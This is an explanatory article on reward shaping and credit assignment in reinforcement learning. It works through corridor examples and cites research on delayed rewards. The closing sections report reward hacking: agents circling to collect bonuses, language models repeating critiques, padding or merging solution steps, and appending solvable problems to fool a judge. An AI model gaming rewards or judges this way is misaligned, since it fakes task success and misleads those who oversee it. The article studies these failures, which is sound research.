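# Reward shaping for tasks with long-delayed consequences, and what potential-based shaping guarantees

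## Learning from rewards that come late

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a number called a reward. From these rewards alone, it must learn to act in a way that collects as much reward as possible over time. If the only reward arrives at the end of a long task, the agent has little information to learn from, so designers often add rewards along the way. Researchers call this reward shaping. The original reward, which defines the task, is called the task reward, and any reward a designer adds during training to guide learning is called a shaping reward.

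### A corridor with five states

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. An agent is in a corridor with five positions, numbered 0 to 4. It can move left or right, but moving left from position 0 leaves it where it is. Entering position 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

A state describes the agent's situation, which in the corridor is just its position. The description has to be complete enough that what happens next depends only on the state and the agent's choice, not on how the agent got there. An action is a choice open to the agent in a state. A transition is a single step, consisting of a state, an action, the reward that follows and the next state. An episode is a run of transitions from a starting state to a terminal state, where the run stops and no more reward can come. In the corridor, state 4 is terminal. A policy gives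 the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, write the return from step t onward as

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

where r(t+1) is the reward for the next move and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The corridor uses γ = 0.9. A reward that arrives on the very next move counts in full, one that arrives a move later counts for 0.9 of its size, and one a further move away for 0.81.

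Discounting gives the agent a reason to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 1, an agent that wandered up and down the corridor a thousand times before entering state 4 would have a return of exactly 1, the same as an agent that walked straight there. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a robot a reward of +1 for escaping from a maze, without discounting, and the robot never gets better at escaping because a faster escape does not increase its return.

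The value function V of a policy gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows that policy. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step in the corridor has an expected return of about 0.27 from state 0. The function Q gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in a state and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action, Q − V, is how much better that action is than what the policy would get from that state on average.

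An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. There may be several, but they all share one value function, V*. It satisfies a rule that Richard Bellman's name is attached to, the Bellman optimality equation. Where moves have certain outcomes, as in the corridor, the rule is short:

V*(s) = the largest value, over the actions open in s, of [reward + γ·V*(next state)]

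We can calculate the corridor's values by working backwards from the end. State 4 is terminal, so its value is 0. Moving right from state 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. No policy can do better, since the corridor gives a single reward of 1. Moving right from state 2 earns no reward and leads to a state with value 1, so the value of state 2 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. State 1 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and state 0 has value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Moving left can only postpone the reward, so the optimal policy moves right everywhere. The table gives the values of both actions, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

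| State | Q of moving right (equal to V*) | Q of moving left | Advantage of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | −0.0729 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | −0.1539 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

In states 1 to 3, a wrong move wastes two steps: the move itself and the move back. In state 0 it wastes only one, because the agent hits the wall and stays where it is.

The optimal values rise steadily toward the goal even though the task reward is zero on every move but the last. An agent that already knew these values, along with each move's reward and next state, could act perfectly by looking one move ahead. It would add each move's reward to γ times the value of the next state and take the move with the larger total. In state 3, moving right gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and moving left gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent would move right. Sutton and Barto point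 out that V* is so useful because it turns a long-term consequence into something the agent can evaluate locally. But the agent starts without these values and has to learn them from a reward that comes late.

### Sparse rewards and delayed rewards

Sparse rewards and delayed rewards are separate problems that are often called by the same name. A reward is sparse if it is almost always zero, and delayed if it arrives long after the action that earned it.

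Advertising gives a case of the first without much of the second. Sutton and Barto describe a system that chose which offer to show visitors to a bank's website and received 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Most people do not click on advertisements, so the reward was very sparse, but a click, when one came, followed directly on the offer. (A patient system might also care how today's offer affects next month's visit, and then delay comes back in.)

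An action's effects can be delayed even when rewards are frequent. In another of their examples, an agent controls the temperature and stirring rate of a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical, and its reward at every step is the current rate of production. A setting that slowly harms the bacteria might reduce the yield only hours later, when its effect is mixed with the effects of everything the agent has done since.

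Rewards in chess are both sparse and delayed. The natural task reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end, so a blunder on move 12 may not affect the reward until move 60. Rewards in the corridor are also sparse and delayed, but the corridor is short enough that this causes only mild difficulty.

Sparse and delayed rewards cause different problems. When rewards are sparse, an agent may act for a very long time without receiving one, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. When a reward is delayed, the agent that receives it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserves the credit, a problem researchers call credit assignment. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) consider this problem a feature of most real decision problems, which take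 a long time to complete and give late feedback with few clues to its cause. Under these conditions, an agent has difficulty telling whether a good outcome came from its decisions or from luck.

In 2016 Gautam Reddy and three colleagues trained an agent to gain height in a simulated glider flying through rising, turbulent air. At first the agent received a reward at the end of each episode based on the altitude gained, a large penalty for touching the ground, and zero at all other times. Sutton and Barto recount that it failed to learn from this reward in episodes of realistic length. After some experimenting, the researchers found that learning went best with a reward at every step that combined the wind's vertical speed and vertical acceleration. The agent then learned to soar, but the new reward was based on the wind instead of the altitude gained. Strong rising air usually goes with gaining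 height but is not the same thing, so the researchers still had to judge the resulting policies by how high the glider climbed.

### Two ways to estimate a value

An agent can learn V from experience in two basic ways, and most algorithms use one of them or a mixture of the two.

In the first approach, used by Monte Carlo methods, the agent plays the episode to the end, computes the return that followed each state, and shifts its estimate for that state toward this return. Over many episodes, the estimates approach the average return from each state. In the second approach, called bootstrapping, the agent updates its estimate after a single transition. It shifts the estimate for the state it just left toward the reward it received plus γ times its current estimate for the next state. Temporal-difference learning algorithms use this approach.

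Sutton and Barto explain the difference with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the highway expecting to need 15 more minutes, then gets stuck behind a slow truck. Ten minutes after the exit, still behind the truck, the driver expects to need another 10. The drive from the exit ends up taking 23 minutes. Suppose the driver corrects an estimate by half its error each time. A driver who waits for the outcome finds that the estimate made at the exit was 8 minutes too low and raises it from 15 to 19. A driver who bootstraps corrects it while still behind the truck, by adding the 10 minutes already spent to the 10 still expected. The total of 20 is 5 more than the original estimate, so the driver raises the estimate to 17.5, and nothing that happens later in the drive affects that correction.

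The contrast is sharper in the corridor. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the agent walks straight from 0 to 4 in its first episode. If it waits for the return, it can move all four estimates at once, toward 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Bootstrapping one step at a time changes only the estimate for state 3, because each earlier move gave no reward and led to a state whose estimate was still zero, so the error was zero.

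Bootstrapping is the poorer method for a single lucky episode, but it can make better use of many episodes. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples has eight episodes and two states, A and B. One episode began in A, moved to B with no reward and ended with no reward. The other seven began in B, and six of these ended with a reward of 1. The natural estimate of B's value is therefore 3/4. Averaging the actual returns gives A a value of 0, because the agent visited A only once and received no reward. Bootstrapping over the same data until the estimates settle gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B. If the state contains everything relevant to the future, 3/4 is probably the better estimate for A.

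They also compared the two methods on a five-state random walk, which is much like the corridor except that the agent moves left or right by chance and can exit at either end. Averaged over 100 runs, bootstrapping came closer to the true values. They say it has usually been faster on tasks that involve chance, but that nobody has proved this in general. An added reward can affect the two methods differently, because bootstrapping learns from the reward at each step and the other method uses only the total.

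### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats a behaviour more often because it was rewarded, for example with food. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, he and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They planned to reward the first swipe, but as Sutton and Barto retell it, they waited a long time and none came. So they began to reward anything remotely like a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only responses that came closer to one. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of its box.

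Skinner had written about reinforcing successive approximations in a book of 1938, but according to Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, he had never shaped a behaviour by hand until that day in the mill. The term itself first appeared in print in 1951, in a short article by Skinner in *Scientific American* on how to teach animals, as Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, reports. A writer for *LOOK* magazine read the article, doubted it, and brought Skinner a young Dalmatian with the request that she learn to run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded her for reaching higher and higher ones. It took twenty minutes. (Dalmatians, Peterson adds, are a breed that likes to jump.)

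In the 1990s, researchers applied the idea to robot learning. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used the phrase "robot shaping" for work in which a training program, instead of a human, rewarded a robot step by step. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used shaping to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Laud (2004) explains the analogy with animal training in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A trainer can feed an animal when it approaches a lever, rather than waiting for it to press the lever by accident. Similarly, a designer can add a second reward to the task reward, positive for a move in a helpful direction and negative for a move away from it.

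The meaning of "shaping" changed when the term moved from animal training to computing, though. Skinner deliberately kept raising his standard, so a pigeon that at first earned food for looking at the ball later earned none for it. Sutton and Barto still use the word in this older sense, for modifying the reward or the task in stages until the agent faces the original problem. In Laud's sense, the usual one in computing, the designer adds a shaping reward to the task reward and may well leave it in place throughout training. If the shaping reward is never removed, it becomes part of what the agent is trying to maximise.

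### Does it change the optimum, and does it help?

Sutton and Barto hold that the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. Sutton and Barto would rather put the designer's knowledge into the agent's initial estimate of the value function instead. Laud takes nearly the opposite view. Because every reinforcement learner already accepts rewards, Laud considers them a natural channel for prior knowledge, and argues that the larger problems are out of reach without such knowledge.

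Both positions have some merit, because an added reward can have two different effects, as the corridor shows. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 2 for entering state 4 instead of the task's reward of 1. Every value doubles and moving right is still optimal, but an agent that has yet to reach state 4 has no more to learn from than before. Suppose instead that the designer leaves the final reward at 1 and adds 0.2 to every move. The agent then has a reward to learn from on its first step. But an agent that never finishes now receives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 2, while an agent that steps from state 3 into state 4 receives only 1.2. The best policy is now to stay in the corridor forever, moving in a loop or bumping into the wall.

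One family of shaping rewards, built from differences in a number that the designer assigns to each state, has been proven not to change which policies are optimal. The proof does not cover how fast the agent learns. For any added reward, whether it changes the optimal policies and whether it helps the agent find one sooner are separate questions.

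## Why credit assignment fails when consequences arrive late

An agent can fail to learn from a late reward in several ways. Discounting may shrink the reward to almost nothing, or a time limit may end the episode before it comes. The agent's estimates may carry the reward back to earlier steps too slowly, or unrelated rewards may hide it. The agent may never come across the reward at all, or may keep no record of the action that earned it. Discounting and time limits can change which policy is optimal, while the other causes mostly make a good policy harder to find.

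### What credit is

Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues collect later paraphrases and find that these agree informally but leave the mathematical definition of credit open. They define the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters because an agent with unlimited episodes could average away most of the noise.

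Most algorithms use Q as an imperfect proxy for an action's influence. In the corridor, moving left from state 3 is the worst mistake available, yet its Q of 0.81 is higher than the 0.729 for moving right from state 0, which is correct. The advantage avoids this problem by comparing actions within the same state. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with Q using a task in which the first action alone decides whether the agent will reach a reward of 1. Once the agent has chosen well, every later action has a Q of 1 (without discounting) but no influence on the outcome.

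An action's influence is hard to learn when its effects come late, when it barely affects the outcome, or when different sequences of moves lead to the same position, which is called a transposition in chess.

### Discounting and time limits

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. That reward would have to be about 23,000 to count as much as an immediate reward of 1. An agent that takes 1 now instead of 20,000 a thousand steps later is therefore choosing optimally under the return it was given.

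Discounting by γ at each step reduces a reward's weight to about 37% after 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent can adapt its behaviour only to consequences within a modest multiple of that distance. Raising γ to 0.999 gives a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of about 37%, but the return then includes many more rewards and therefore more chance variation. Designers often discount to reduce this variation, even though doing so distorts the objective.

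A time limit can remove the consequence entirely. Suppose every episode in the corridor starts in state 0 and stops after three moves. The agent never reaches state 4, so every policy has a return of zero and is optimal. If each move right also carries a penalty of 0.01, the best policy is to keep moving left into the wall until the episode ends, even though in the full task the reward for reaching state 4 still far outweighs the penalties along the way.

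When a time limit ends an episode, the algorithm can partly compensate by adding the estimated value of the state the agent had reached, instead of treating that state as terminal. Hung and colleagues did this in their control experiments, where they cut episodes into shorter windows. The remedy depends on other experience that continues past that state. If every episode in the corridor ends after three moves from state 0, the agent never acts in state 3, and its estimate for that state stays at its initial value.

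### One state further back per episode

Even if the reward arrives and counts in full, bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states slowly. Suppose an agent walks straight through the corridor in every episode. All its estimates start at 0, and after each move it shifts the estimate for the state it left halfway toward the new target (a step size α of 0.5).

| Episodes completed | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
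|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Value to be learned | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

State 0's estimate doesn't change until the fourth episode, and its first update moves it only a sixteenth of the way to its true value, because the reward has been halved four times by then. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which proposes moving the final reward to earlier steps, proves the general result. If all estimates start at zero, the only reward comes at the end, and α is fixed and below 1, the estimate for the action taken i steps before the last one stays at zero for at least i episodes. Ignoring discounting, its first update is α^(i+1) times the reward.

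Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude from this that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay, but their proof covers only the size of the first update. In a corridor 100 steps long, an agent with α = 0.1 would first update the starting state's estimate by only 10^−100 of the correct value. But later updates are much larger, so if the agent kept walking straight, the estimate would be about halfway to the correct value after 1,000 episodes. The number of episodes needed here grows in proportion to the delay. Their claim is about agents that take varying routes, where the reward has to pass back through many different states. Learning is surely slower in that case, but the proof does not show how much slower.

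The step size can also make learning exponentially slow. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) analyses Q-learning, which bootstraps from the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. It gives a simple example in which the time to converge grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) when the step size at update t is 1/t. If the step size shrinks more slowly, as 1/t^ω with ω between 1/2 and 1, the growth is only polynomial. The corridor example suggests that 1/t is slow because it gives every past target equal weight, including the early targets that were zero before the reward had travelled back.

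An eligibility trace speeds up learning by keeping a fading record of recent states, so that one prediction error can correct the values of all of them at once. The correction is multiplied by γλ for each step back, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, a state 20 steps back receives about 12% of the correction, and a state 100 steps back receives about 0.003%.

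Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed a task called Trace-Back to measure propagation on its own. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the return. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, for a return of 100. Any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves are random, but they add no noise to the return. Exploration is also fairly easy, because the agent makes a random move 20% of the time and should try the up-then-right opening about once in 400 episodes even when it prefers other moves. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods, which use the full return, solve this task very quickly.

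Q-learning with eligibility traces took an average of 14,720 episodes to solve the task when the delay was 6 steps, 44,017 at 10 steps and 186,874 at 20. RUDDER needed about 1,000 at every delay. The growth for Q-learning is closer to the square of the delay than to an exponential. If the number of episodes had kept tripling every four steps, as it did between 6 and 10, it would have passed 680,000 at a delay of 20.

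The paper also tested potential-based shaping, which adds rewards known to leave the optimal policies unchanged, with potentials taken from the paper's own method's predictions. At a delay of 20, the original form needed between 170,000 and 190,000 episodes, hardly better than no shaping. Look-back advice, a variant that also scores actions, needed about 36,000 at best.

### Noise from everything in between

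An agent that waits for the full return has no propagation problem, but every reward that follows an action becomes part of that action's score. Suppose an early choice is worth 1, and 100 later rewards have nothing to do with it and vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the return has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, ten times the effect the agent is trying to detect. If the agent tries each of two options in n episodes, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

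√(2 × 100 / n)

The agent needs 800 episodes per option to bring this down to 0.5, half the size of the effect. With 1,000 later rewards, it would need 8,000.

Another of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' tasks, The Choice, comes close to this calculation. The agent makes one real decision, at the start, and then wanders at random between "charged" and "neutral" states. Each visit to a charged state changes the final reward, upward or downward depending on the first decision. A fixed offset cancels these changes on average, so the only lasting difference between the two options is a bonus for one of them. A Monte Carlo learner needed an average of 10,921 episodes at a delay of 10 steps and 73,243 at a delay of 50. The variance in this task grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a rise of roughly this size is what one would expect. (Q-learning did worse still, with 66,141 episodes at a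 delay of 10 and 466,531 at 40.)

In Monte Carlo methods, chance variation at a late step adds noise to the estimate of every earlier state that can lead there. It has been proved that the number of affected estimates can at first grow exponentially with each step back, until it includes nearly all states.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly, have the same problem. The basic version makes each action more or less probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Hung and colleagues derive the signal-to-noise ratio of this adjustment for a task with an unrelated stretch in the middle. Without discounting, when the unrelated rewards vary a lot, the ratio is inversely proportional to their variance. Averaging over twice as many episodes doubles the ratio, so an agent can compensate by collecting a great deal more experience. Subtracting a prediction of the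 return also helps, but it removes only the variation that the agent can predict.

### Rewards never found and actions never recorded

Slow propagation and noise matter only if the agent sometimes receives the reward. An agent that moves left or right at random with equal probability takes 20 moves on average to reach the end of the five-state corridor, and 420 to reach the end of a corridor 20 steps long. If every move left instead sends the agent back to position 0, the averages rise to 30 moves and about 2.1 million, since the agent needs 20 consecutive moves to the right to finish the longer corridor. This is a failure of exploration, and better credit assignment can't fix it because the agent has not yet received any reward.

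More experience may not help either if the agent's state leaves out the action that mattered. Suppose state 4 gives a reward only if the agent picked up a key in position 0, and the agent's state is only its position. If the agent takes the key in half its episodes, it learns a value of about 0.5 for state 3, an average over episodes with and without the key. One-step bootstrapping then gives no credit for taking the key, however many episodes the agent plays, because the next state is the same whether or not it does. Using the full return or adding the key to the state would reveal the difference.

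In the extreme case, an agent receives only one score for the whole episode, as when a program designs a molecule step by step and can test it only when it is complete. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. The current state may not contain enough information to account for this score. In the worst case, the agent would have to try every possible sequence of actions, and there are more than a million with two actions and 20 steps. Ren and colleagues therefore assume that the score is roughly a sum of contributions from individual steps. This is reasonable when the score is the distance a robot has run, but much less so when the agent is scored on opening a lock that requires every digit to be right.

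### Separating memory, delay and noise

Hung and colleagues built a set of tasks in which they could vary these causes separately. In each task, the agent moves through simulated rooms, which it sees in the first person, and goes through three phases. In the first, it can see or do something but gets no reward. In the second, it collects apples for 30 seconds, for rewards unrelated to the other phases. In the third, it can earn a final reward that depends on the first phase. At 15 steps per second, the second phase alone puts 450 steps between the early action and its consequence.

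In Passive Visual Match, the agent first sees a coloured square and later has to pick the same colour from four. The task requires memory, but the only decision that matters comes just before the reward. An agent with a searchable memory, trained to store what it had seen in enough detail to reconstruct it, solved the task with a γ of only 0.96. It needed about as many episodes whether the intervening apple phase lasted 0 seconds or 60. An agent without that memory did only slightly better than chance. A long gap therefore does little harm when the agent remembers the cue and has no early decision to learn.

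Active Visual Match adds an early decision because the agent has to search two rooms to find the square. The same agent with searchable memory could still learn to search when the apples were worth nothing and γ was close enough to 1. When a varying number of apples were worth 1 point each, it learned slowly with γ = 0.998. When they were worth 5 points each, the apple rewards had a variance of 630 (a standard deviation of about 25 points), and none of the standard agents learned to search. The gap was 30 seconds in all three versions. With γ = 0.96, the agent scored about 4.5 points, slightly above chance, because it sometimes saw the square by accident.

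Poor memory is unlikely to explain the failure in Key-to-Door. The agent has to pick up a key before the apple phase to open a door after it, and walking to the door is the right final move whatever the agent remembers. With γ = 1 and little variation in the apple rewards, even agents without the searchable memory learned to take the key. Performance fell steadily as Hung and colleagues increased the variation. Their method adds the value predicted at a later moment to the reward at the earlier moment the agent is recalling. It solved the task in a setting where the other agents did not reliably pick up the key.

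They rightly call the three-phase structure contrived, but it gives good evidence that an otherwise harmless delay can make credit assignment fail when enough unrelated reward arrives during it.

### One score for a long episode

Most of these causes affect language-model agents at once. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents that operate websites. The model sees a page and an instruction, then clicks, types or scrolls, and repeats this until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of interactions. A language model acting as judge gives 1 if the agent has met the goal and 0 otherwise.

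Success can be rare at the start. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, the open model Gemma 3 12B succeeded 6.4% of the time before additional training. Many current training methods, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compare several attempts at the same task, so they have nothing to compare in a group where every attempt fails. At a success rate of 6.4%, a group of eight independent attempts would contain no success about 59% of the time, and more often if some tasks are much harder than others. Wang and colleagues found that even agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from 2025, got stuck partway through nearly half of their attempts.

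When an attempt succeeds, the simplest approach gives every action in it the same credit. An agent that opens the wrong menu, backs out and then completes the order is rewarded for the wrong menu as much as for the final click. In a failed attempt, the correct early steps get the same blame as the mistake. With enough attempts, these errors can average out, since a useless step should appear in both successes and failures. Ren and colleagues describe a method that relies on this, scoring each action in each state by the average return of all the episodes that contained it.

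This averaging needs the same situation to come up repeatedly, and for web agents it rarely does. A page alone does not show what the agent has already typed or opened, so Wang and colleagues include all past actions in the state. This makes almost every state after the first few steps new, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

Bootstrapping from learned values would avoid giving everything the same score, but value would again have to pass from state to state, which is slow and error-prone. The June 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* expresses doubt that current Q-learning algorithms can handle problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and computing power. The essay presents this as a current belief and 100 as a rough figure.

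## How added rewards get exploited

When a designer adds rewards for progress, each rewarded move may look helpful by itself, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over the whole episode. If some other behaviour collects more from the added rewards than doing the task does, that behaviour becomes optimal, and an agent that learns well is likely to learn it.

### The bicycle and the soccer ball

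Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

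*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which introduced potential-based shaping, describes a similar case in robot soccer. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded their agent for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could.

Toryn Klassen's lecture slides on that paper (2016) reduce the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions and a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, every other move carries a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving toward the goal. A step forward is now worth 2 and a step back −1, so each lap of two steps earns 1. The agent can collect the goal's reward only once but can repeat the laps forever, so circling is better. Raising the goal's reward to a million would not help,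 because the bonus would still exceed 2, the total penalty for the lap's two steps.

### How small a bonus can be

With discounting, endless laps have a finite value, and we can calculate in the corridor how large the bonus has to be before they beat finishing. Suppose the designer adds b for every step right and nothing for a step left. From state 1, the direct route takes three steps right, and the last one also earns the task reward of 1:

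going to the goal = b(1 + γ + γ²) + γ²

An agent that moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 earns b on every second move:

looping = b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²)

With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, going to the goal gives a return of 1.08 and looping gives 0.53. With the same bonus and γ = 0.99, going to the goal gives 1.28 and looping gives 5.03.

An agent does better by looping between states 2 and 3 than between states 1 and 2, because it collects an extra bonus on the way. Once in state 3, it can finish for b + 1, or step back and keep looping for γb/(1 − γ²). The table gives the bonus size at which each loop becomes better than finishing.

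| γ | Loop between states 1 and 2 | Loop between states 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.317 | 0.268 |
| 0.99 | 0.0207 | 0.0205 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

If the bonus is larger than the figure in the right-hand column, the optimal policy loops to keep collecting it and never enters state 4. For γ close to 1, that figure is roughly 2(1 − γ). Designers raise γ to give late rewards more weight, but moving γ ten times closer to 1 makes the largest safe bonus about ten times smaller, so shaping is most dangerous in the long tasks that seem to need it most.

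### Loops and delays

Reward functions written by language models can have the same flaw as the bicycle's. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and trained agents on them with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

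This is unsurprising, because with the experiments' discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every move adds up to a return of 2. An agent circling the smallest possible square has to turn after each step forward, which halves the return to about 1, and MiniGrid's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Agents without any added reward succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so the bad bonus probably did no harm compared with no shaping, but a hand-written reward raised success to 100%.

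A bonus for every move, whatever its direction, gives the agent a reason to avoid ending the episode, as the 0.2 bonus did in the corridor. A much smaller bonus is enough. In state 3, once the bonus exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, staying in the corridor forever is better than finishing. This threshold is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. Wang, Tang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses can favour delaying the end of an episode, though they argue this from theory and do not measure it.

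One documented case involves language models, whose episodes last as long as they keep writing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare two answers, write critiques of them and choose the better one. A model rewarded only for its choice can guess right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques in 26% of cases when it chose correctly. The researchers therefore added a process reward for critiques that resembled a human reviewer's. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised scores on all seven benchmarks by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

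With longer training, however, the model learned to write the same critique over and over, which made its responses extremely long. The process reward kept rising while the outcome reward, for choosing correctly, fell. Wang, Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition raised the process reward, but their similarity score depended partly on the share of the model's points that matched the human ones. If one of the model's four points matches and it repeats that point five more times, six of its nine points match.

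An earlier version of the process reward used recall, which measures how many of the human reviewer's points the model covered and ignores anything else it wrote. The model began writing far too many critiques, and its benchmark scores fell. Yet on 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, recall had agreed with their labels 94% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the comparing, more often than any alternative they tried. Good agreement with people on existing text is therefore weak evidence that a measure will stay reliable once a model trains against it.

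### Milestones without the finish

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The correct answer, 117, earned a reward of 1. For other solutions, a second language model checked for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, for a total of 0.60. An answer of 118, which comes from counting x = y = 0 twice, also earned 0.60.

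These milestones helped a lot when the model could already sometimes solve the problem. A model that began at about 4% correct reached 10% with a reward for the final answer alone and 92% with the milestones. But Clay and colleagues also tested a model they had first trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. They interpret this as partial learning, which is reasonable, but 0.6 is also the maximum reward for a solution without the right answer.

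The optimum had not changed here, since a correct answer still earned a reward of 1. The model stalled because it never produced 117 and never received the larger reward. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement in a model that never solved the problem. Milestones can also change the optimum if an agent has to choose between collecting them and finishing, as a chess program might have to choose between taking a piece and winning.

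Rewarding near misses can hold a model back in the same way. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues asked for an exact 68-character film quote and based the added reward on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's text into the quote. A text with one wrong letter scored 0.985. The added reward raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 10% to 49%. But a version that had already practised the quote did worse with this reward than with the all-or-nothing one, probably because near misses earned almost as much as the exact text.

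### More steps, or fewer

An agent that divides its own work into steps can change its reward without changing the work itself. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths problems with rewards from a second model, which marked each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and then gave a verdict on the whole. In one version, the verdict made up 60% of the reward and the share of correct steps 40%. As training went on, the model split its solutions into smaller and smaller steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, when it used a separate step to state that a number is written in base b.

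A solution with two wrong steps out of ten earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for its steps. If the model adds 30 trivial steps, 38 of 40 are correct and the steps earn 0.38. Padding can never make a solution with a failing verdict score higher than one with a passing verdict, because the first earns at most 0.4 and the second at least 0.6. Even so, this version had the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

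Another version had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, so a flawless solution earned 1 in total whatever its length. But the training method also subtracts the average step reward, taken over a group of solutions, from each step's reward. A flawless solution with K steps then scores 1 − K × (average), apart from a scaling factor. When the average is positive, a flawless solution scores higher with fewer steps, and the model began writing its entire solution as a single step.

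Adding trivial steps or merging real ones changes the reward even if the judge marks every step correctly, so a perfect judge would not have prevented either exploit. Other exploits depend on the judge's mistakes. Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the format of answers, models would fail a problem and then append an unrelated one they could solve, and the judge gave full marks. With the two judges that assessed individual steps, the training reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy dropped almost to zero.

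### Rewards tuned by trial and error

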